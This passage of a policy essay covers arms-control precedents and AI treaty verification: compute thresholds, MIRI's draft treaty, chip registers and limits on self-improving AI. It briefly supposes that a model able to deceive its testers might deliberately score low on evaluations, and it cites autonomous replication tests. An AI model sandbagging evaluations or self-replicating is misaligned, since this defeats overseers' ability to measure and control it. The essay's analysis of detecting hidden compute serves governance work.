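The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies to a much larger industry. The last step in making a chemical weapon can be very quick, since some nerve agents are made by mixing two ingredients shortly before use. The convention therefore covers the ingredients as well as the finished poisons, and sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists called schedules.

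The Chemical Weapons Convention has lighter rules for chemicals with more lawful uses. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and a few ingredients with almost no other use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction but is also used in inks and dyes. Plants handling more than a tonne a year must generally declare it, and inspectors may visit those handling more than ten. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in very large quantities, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Declarations for these chemicals start at 30 tonnes a year and inspections at 200.

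This arrangement gives less time than the radar limits did. Governments must declare the next year's planned production of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins, but they can report additional production as little as five days ahead. A violator would report nothing, so the warning would have to come from an inspection, a suspicious order or a spy. Before the pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year out of roughly 5,000 that were open to inspection. At that rate, they would visit the average site about once every 20 years, though they visited the more worrying plants much more often.

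Companies must keep records, file declarations and let inspectors in, but they can still make nearly everything they made before. The drawback of this light burden is that some dangerous chemicals are not on the lists. Chlorine is unlisted because the world uses it to clean drinking water. International investigators found that Syrian government forces dropped it on towns after Syria joined the convention in 2013, though Syria denied this. The Novichok nerve agents were also unlisted when an attacker used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, and governments added them afterwards.

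The convention also forbids making or holding any toxic chemical or ingredient for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed, so a violator cannot escape the law by inventing a new substance. Using chlorine or Novichok as a weapon was therefore always a breach. The lists determine where inspectors routinely look.

### Why the test ban covers only explosions

In 1994, when governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, Germany and Sweden proposed that it also forbid preparing for a test. This would have applied to secret preparations such as the Soviet Union's in 1961. The proposal had wide support among countries without nuclear weapons, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Monitoring stations mostly detect a test after it has happened, so a ban on preparations could have let governments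 act beforehand.

France, Russia, Britain, the United States and, to many people's surprise, Australia lobbied hard against banning test preparations. They argued that preparations would be difficult to define and to tell apart from legitimate work, and that checking for them would make verification more expensive and complicated. Sweden's ambassador, Lars Norberg, conceded that preparations would be difficult to define and verify, but thought it "logical" to include at least the direct preparations for a test.

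Iran suggested closing the test sites and destroying their equipment instead. This would have been easier to check, and UNIDIR reports an unspoken worry that a ban on preparations would bring intrusive inspections to other nuclear facilities. Algeria, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Ukraine supported Iran's proposal. The United States refused, saying the sites were also research laboratories, and Iran's supporters never proposed treaty text.

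In March 1995 Australia proposed wording that prohibited "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and this became the treaty's central rule. In October Germany and Sweden still wanted the ban to cover preparations for a test, according to ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), but countries with rival texts were under growing pressure to withdraw them. Austria, which supported the Australian wording, told the Conference on Disarmament that it could be flexible about preparations because they were among the matters "beyond the purview of reasonable verification".

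The objection about definition was serious. When the United States suspended testing in October 1992, Britain already had a nuclear device in a shaft in Nevada. Britain never exploded it, but a ban on preparations would have made placing it there a breach. The drafters would presumably also have had to decide whether digging the shaft or training the crew was a breach. The nuclear powers also had another reason to object. As ACRONYM records, President Clinton accepted a complete ban on explosions in August 1995 on the understanding that the United States would keep a "basic capability" to resume testing. A strict ban on preparations could have forbidden much of that capability.

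India's experience suggests that a ban on preparing for nuclear tests might have given weeks of warning if a government was careless, but none if the work was well hidden. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at India's test site. The United States protested, and India did not test. Before its tests of May 1998, India hid the work from satellites much more carefully, and the American government learned of the explosions when India announced them. Any warning would probably have been short, because the shafts already existed and the scientists reportedly received their orders only about a month before the tests.

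### Comparing the four

| Precursor | Does the breach need it? | How long does it take? | Can outsiders see it? | Does it have lawful uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large radars | Yes, with the technology of 1972 | Years | Yes, by satellite | Yes: early warning and tracking satellites |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Yes, unless the state can buy or steal the material | Years | Often, but a state can build underground | Yes: reactor fuel |
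| Listed chemicals | Not always: chlorine and new poisons are alternatives | Days to months | Rarely, without entering the plant | Almost none for Schedule 1, many for Schedule 3 |
| Preparations for a test | Yes | Weeks, if the shaft exists | Sometimes | Yes: other experiments at the same site |

Nearly all of these precursors had lawful uses, and negotiators rarely banned one outright. Instead, they attached a condition that an honest user could meet fairly easily but a violator could not. A radar that faces outward can still warn of an attack, and a company that reports its thiodiglycol can still make ink. Germany and Sweden had no comparable condition to offer for test preparations, which may partly explain why they lost.

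### Punishing a breach that has not hurt anyone

A government can lawfully come close to an early line, which is a serious drawback. The Soviet Union built eight other radars of the Krasnoyarsk type in permitted places, and American officials worried that even these might be preparation for a nationwide defence. A declared and fully inspected enrichment plant also brings a state closer to a bomb, and Wohlstetter made the same complaint about plutonium stocks. Moving the line earlier reduces the problem but restricts more legitimate activity.

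Crossing an early line is also hard to punish. The radar at Krasnoyarsk had hurt nobody, and its purpose was open to argument. After the United States raised the matter in the autumn of 1983, the Soviet government tried to trade the breach for concessions. In 1985 it offered to stop construction if the Americans gave up two radars of their own, in Greenland and England. It halted the work in October 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, it then offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. The Soviet Union did not agree to remove the radar unconditionally until September 1989. The next month its foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty, which Soviet officials had already acknowledged in an internal note in 1986.

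More than six years passed between detection and a promise to remove the radar. If construction had kept to the expected schedule, the radar would have been working for about two of those years. The delay did little harm because the radar was still an empty shell in 1987, and because a nationwide defence needed much more than one radar. There would not have been time for such a slow response if the precursor had come immediately before the harm.

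Some American officials wanted to abandon the treaty in response. This would have been a poor choice, because it would have freed the Soviet Union to build as many radars as it liked. A severe response to an early breach can destroy an agreement that is still mostly working, and a violator may count on other governments to recognize this. Allies may also be unwilling to impose costly sanctions over an unfinished building.

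On the other hand, an early breach may need less punishment. The gain from a half-built radar is small, so by Becker's rule a modest penalty could outweigh it. The injured side can also ask for the building to be demolished, but no such remedy exists after a city has been bombed or a file copied. Some early breaches do bring penalties. In June 2010, nine months after Fordow was exposed, the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran, partly because of that plant.

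Fetter points out that warning and the threat of a response strengthen each other, because governments can coordinate a stronger response if they learn of a violation sooner and with more certainty. But they still have to agree on that response while the violation looks minor. The Soviet Union eventually gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar and received nothing in return, but the only clear penalty was the money it had wasted on building it.

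## Earlier steps that AI prohibitions could target

Secretly training a banned AI model takes chips, a building and a lot of electricity, so governments could regulate those things, much as they regulated radars and enrichment plants. Stealing a finished model requires none of them, and neither does a model's escape onto other people's computers. For those breaches, the law would have to target an earlier step, either how the developer trained and guarded the model or the tests that showed what it could do.

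| Breach | Earlier step | How long the step lasts | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training | Buying or diverting chips | No typical length: a buyer can spread purchases over years | Chip makers, dealers and customs officers |
| Secret training | Building a data centre | About 4 months for the fastest so far, 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site | Satellite analysts, electricity companies and builders, if the site is large |
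| Secret training | The training run itself | Usually weeks to months | Inspectors on site, or monitors attached to the chips |
| Weight theft | Training a model before its developer can guard it | As long as the run | Security auditors with access to the company |
| Autonomous replication | Reaching a set score in copying tests | 9 months from 6% to 81% success in Palisade's tests | The developer, and any outside testers it admits |

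The construction times come from Epoch AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) used them to work out how much notice a country should have to give before leaving an AI agreement. It recommended four months, so that the remaining members could stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired the chips and begun to build.

A large data centre does fairly well on the four tests of a good precursor, except that it has many lawful uses. A government that already owns one can also skip the construction and only has to change what its chips are doing, just as Wohlstetter's state with a legal stock of plutonium only has to change what it does with the plutonium.

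### How long a training run takes

The leading companies do not publish the length of their current runs, but we can estimate it from the amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations if they ran at half their top speed. Scaling that figure up gives:

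| Operations in the run | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 | 3.2 years | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 | 32 years | 3.2 years | 117 days | 12 days |

Real runs take longer than this estimate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3×10^24 operations on 2,048 chips of similar speed. The same arithmetic gives 17 days for that run, but it took nearly two months. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips might therefore take a month or more instead of 12 days, although chips newer than the H100 are faster and would shorten it.

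A run in a bigger data centre is a worse precursor because it finishes sooner. Suppose governments need 60 days to stop a run after detecting it. On the table's figures, a run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips leaves a response window of 57 days. With 100,000 chips the window is minus 48 days, so even instant detection would be too late. If the law also required the owner to declare the data centre before building it, and construction took four months, the window for the 100,000-chip run would grow to about 72 days.

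### Guarding a model before training it

A thief with a fast connection can copy a one-terabyte model in about two hours, so a ban on theft leaves almost no time to detect the theft before it is complete. A government could instead prohibit companies from training a very capable model until the facility that will store its weights meets a security standard, such as level four on RAND's scale. A company that started training without meeting the standard would be in breach from the first day. If the training run takes 117 days and the government needs 20 days to halt it, inspectors have 97 days to discover that the security is inadequate.

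Checking whether a data centre caps its outgoing traffic would require access to the company, because satellites cannot show this. A spy might also steal a partly trained version of the model, although it would be weaker than the finished one.

The main difficulty is that a strict rule would stop the most advanced training until security improved, perhaps for years, because no leading laboratory is publicly known to have reached level four. Governments could require a lower level at first and raise it later, but that would leave the best models vulnerable to the most capable spies for longer.

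### Setting a capability limit below the danger point

Test results indicate more directly than compute whether a model could replicate itself. A regulator could set a score at which the developer must stop and add safeguards. That score would have to be well below the level at which the model becomes dangerous, because the next version might be much more capable and the tests might miss part of what the current one can do.

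Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 80% of a set of copying tasks. Successive models have improved by up to 30 percentage points, and testers have sometimes underestimated a model by 10. Regulators should then set the limit at 40%, because a model that scores just below that might really be capable of nearly 50%, and its successor might reach nearly 80%. More frequent testing would let regulators restrict fewer models. If the developer also tested saved versions during training, so that consecutive tested versions were no more than 10 points apart, the limit could rise to 60%.

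However, nobody knows where the danger point is. Palisade measured its 81% on poorly defended machines, so the same model would do worse against a well-run network. A model that could deceive its testers might also score low on purpose.

AI companies have begun to discuss limits of this kind for general ability. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. This measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss means a better model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains the accompanying proposal, under which laboratories would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

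Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

The figures also show why the margin has to be generous. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's unreleased model from November scored markedly higher on the company's overall measure of ability than its best public model. A rule that applied only at release would have missed that jump.

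### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an example of a treaty that targets early steps. Scher and colleagues published the full text in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026. The treaty aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and make up its first Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections.

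The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Size of the run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Nothing |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | A report beforehand, including code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | A ban, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 spent on further training of an existing model | A ban |

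DeepSeek's V3 would have been illegal under these rules. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas inspectors can measure compute. In the middle band, they would also use test results. The technical body could ask for saved versions of a model during training and pause the run if they looked worrying.

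Countries would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and to move them into declared buildings. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would watch the declared chips continuously, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

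The 16-chip limit matches the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small unregistered group could not easily carry out a banned run by itself.

The draft's most controversial part restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think compute limits would fail without such a ban. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so the tracking and interviews that Barnett suggested look feasible. The draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

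### When one side suspects the other

A country that suspects a breach would first ask for an explanation. The other country would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Any member could take "protective actions", which range from hacking the project to bombing it, after sanctions and other pressure, or sooner in an emergency.

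These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but the low legal limit helps because it makes a run illegal long before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a country starts a run on 1,000 hidden chips and needs 10^25 operations for something dangerous. The run would cross the limit on day 12 but would not finish until day 117. If a rival becomes suspicious on day 30, gets an unsatisfactory answer on day 35, and persuades the council to act within another five days, inspectors could arrive on day 41.

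The draft also avoids a dispute like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what a run is for.

However, the council can order an inspection only by consensus. As long as the United States and China are its only members, either could veto an inspection of its own sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, allowed a majority of a 15-member council to order one. The newer version is probably easier for the two governments to accept, but it leaves each relying on its own spies, with force as the last resort if the other refuses an inspection.

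Under the draft, members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack on their data centres. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise, particularly if it thinks the accusation behind the attack is false.

### How a compute threshold erodes

A fixed compute threshold becomes weaker as developers learn to get the same results from less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If a result takes *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes

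*C* / *g*^*t*.

With *C* at 10^25, *g* at 6 and *t* at 3, the answer is 10^25 / 216, or about 5×10^22. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold a year, which is slower but leads the same way:

| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold a year | Time on 16 H100s | Operations needed, threefold a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 20 years | 10^25 | 20 years |
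| 1 | 1.7×10^24 | 3.3 years | 3.3×10^24 | 6.7 years |
| 2 | 2.8×10^23 | 7 months | 1.1×10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 4.6×10^22 | 34 days | 3.7×10^23 | 9 months |

After about 15 months at the faster rate, training a model that the draft bans today would take fewer operations than the 10^24 limit. After three years, a group with 16 unregistered chips could train it in about a month. The run would still be illegal without approval because it would exceed 10^22 operations, but inspectors would have no registered site to visit.

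The erosion also shortens the time available to respond. In the example with 1,000 hidden chips, the dangerous run took 117 days. A year later, at sixfold, it would take fewer than 20, and the rival that became suspicious on day 30 would be too late. (The window in Gan's model of a pause shrinks as well, though there the cause is growing computing power.)

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A regulator who lowered the threshold only once a year could leave it too high for months after such an invention. The draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately, for 30 days, before the council has to agree.

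These figures are averages, and nobody has shown that the computation needed falls at the same rate for every ability. Some methods work well only in large runs, so a small group might not get the full benefit. Researchers usually need a lot of computation to discover an efficient method, even if others can then use it with little.

### Anthropic's disclosure

According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. He said that much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms, not only from more computation. He also said that the 10^26 threshold in California's law could miss capable models and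 had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead.

The next day backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong who had read the same figure in Kaplan's article, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. The comment, in *backslashN's Shortform*, referred to Plan A, which assumed that researchers could safely publish better methods because governments would monitor every data centre large enough to use them. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out the strongest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations.

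The reply is fair, but it holds only temporarily. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train now will take 10^26 in about 15 months. Anthropic also thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so others may need more computation for the same result until they learn or steal its methods.

The disclosure weakens some proposals more than others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from MIRI's 10^24 to 10^27. A ban at 10^27 would have allowed most 2026 Claude models, although both proposals with that limit would also require a license for runs above 10^25.

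### When hidden data centres become too small to find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They divide enforcement into three jobs: preventing registered chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for a violation falls.

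Satellite analysts can usually recognise a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, which draws 10 megawatts, by its cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the rooftop cooling units look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Electricity records have a similar limit, since a container of 100 chips uses about as much power as an ordinary mid-sized business.

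At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $300 million, which many governments and companies could afford. Under the ideal conditions in the earlier table, they could perform 10^26 operations in 117 days, about the amount Anthropic says is enough for models near the frontier. With methods as good as Anthropic's, a project just too small for satellites to recognise could therefore already train such a model in four months, or perhaps a year at DeepSeek's efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a site with 1,000 chips could do the same about 15 months from now.

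The breaking point of 10,000 chips is uncertain. It rests on one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, especially with help from informers. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried hard to hide a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips.

Tracking new chips looks more promising. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips use. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips already sold. Epoch AI can name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a closer look, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Governments that expect to want an agreement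 later therefore have good reason to start a chip register now, before the number of untracked chips grows.

### Limiting AI that improves AI

If AI systems take over AI research, efficiency could improve much faster than sixfold a year. On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect asked governments to limit "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself, until developers can do it safely. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) objects that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. It says governments should build on those limits to create a common threshold that independent experts verify and an authority enforces. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed.

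Their complaint has some merit. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules as their models became better at it. Each company may have had good reasons, but outsiders cannot rely on a limit that the company can change.

Anthropic's leaders have asked for something similar. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include a "speed limit" to prevent it.

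A regulator would have trouble measuring such a gradual change, which satellites can't detect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

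For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a foreign government would have to trust METR's account of the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. An inspector from a rival state would presumably get less access than METR, and would be tempted to share the developer's methods with their own government.

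### Harmless work, small runs and released models

Rules on early steps mostly affect people who mean no harm. MIRI says its 16-chip limit is about the size of the computing cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Hobbyists would rarely notice it, and companies could keep running existing models in monitored buildings. But researchers with an idea for a more efficient training method might have to abandon it. Powers that let a government track AI researchers could also help it persecute them. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more. How convincing this is depends on whether the reader expects superintelligence soon.

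A less restrictive law could require registration of training runs above 10^25 operations without banning any, so most researchers would have no new duties. Registration would give governments warning of a dangerous project, but they would still have to agree on how to respond.

Developers can also make a model more capable without another large run, by giving it more time to think about each question or finding better ways to prompt it. The MIRI draft limits further training but not prompting, and it leaves everyday use of models mostly unrestricted. Scher and colleagues defended this by arguing that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They conceded that more capable systems would also require controls on use, which would be more intrusive. By late 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI had begun to automate parts of its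 own development, so a treaty written today would probably need those controls from the start.

Some critics reject compute thresholds altogether. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds are likely to fail. Anthropic's disclosure supports her argument. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended the thresholds the same year, recommended them only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The criticism applies much less to that use than to a ban, because a filter set too low subjects some harmless models to an unnecessary test. A threshold will fail in either role unless regulators revise it, and the test results can help them decide where to move the filter.

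These rules can do little about models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had released the weights of many of them. The draft would let people keep using the released models and forbid only modifications that take more than 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in 73 days, at a site that inspectors would have no reason to visit. A ban on an early step works only for models that nobody has trained yet, so each powerful model that a company releases before an agreement permanently reduces what the agreement can prevent.
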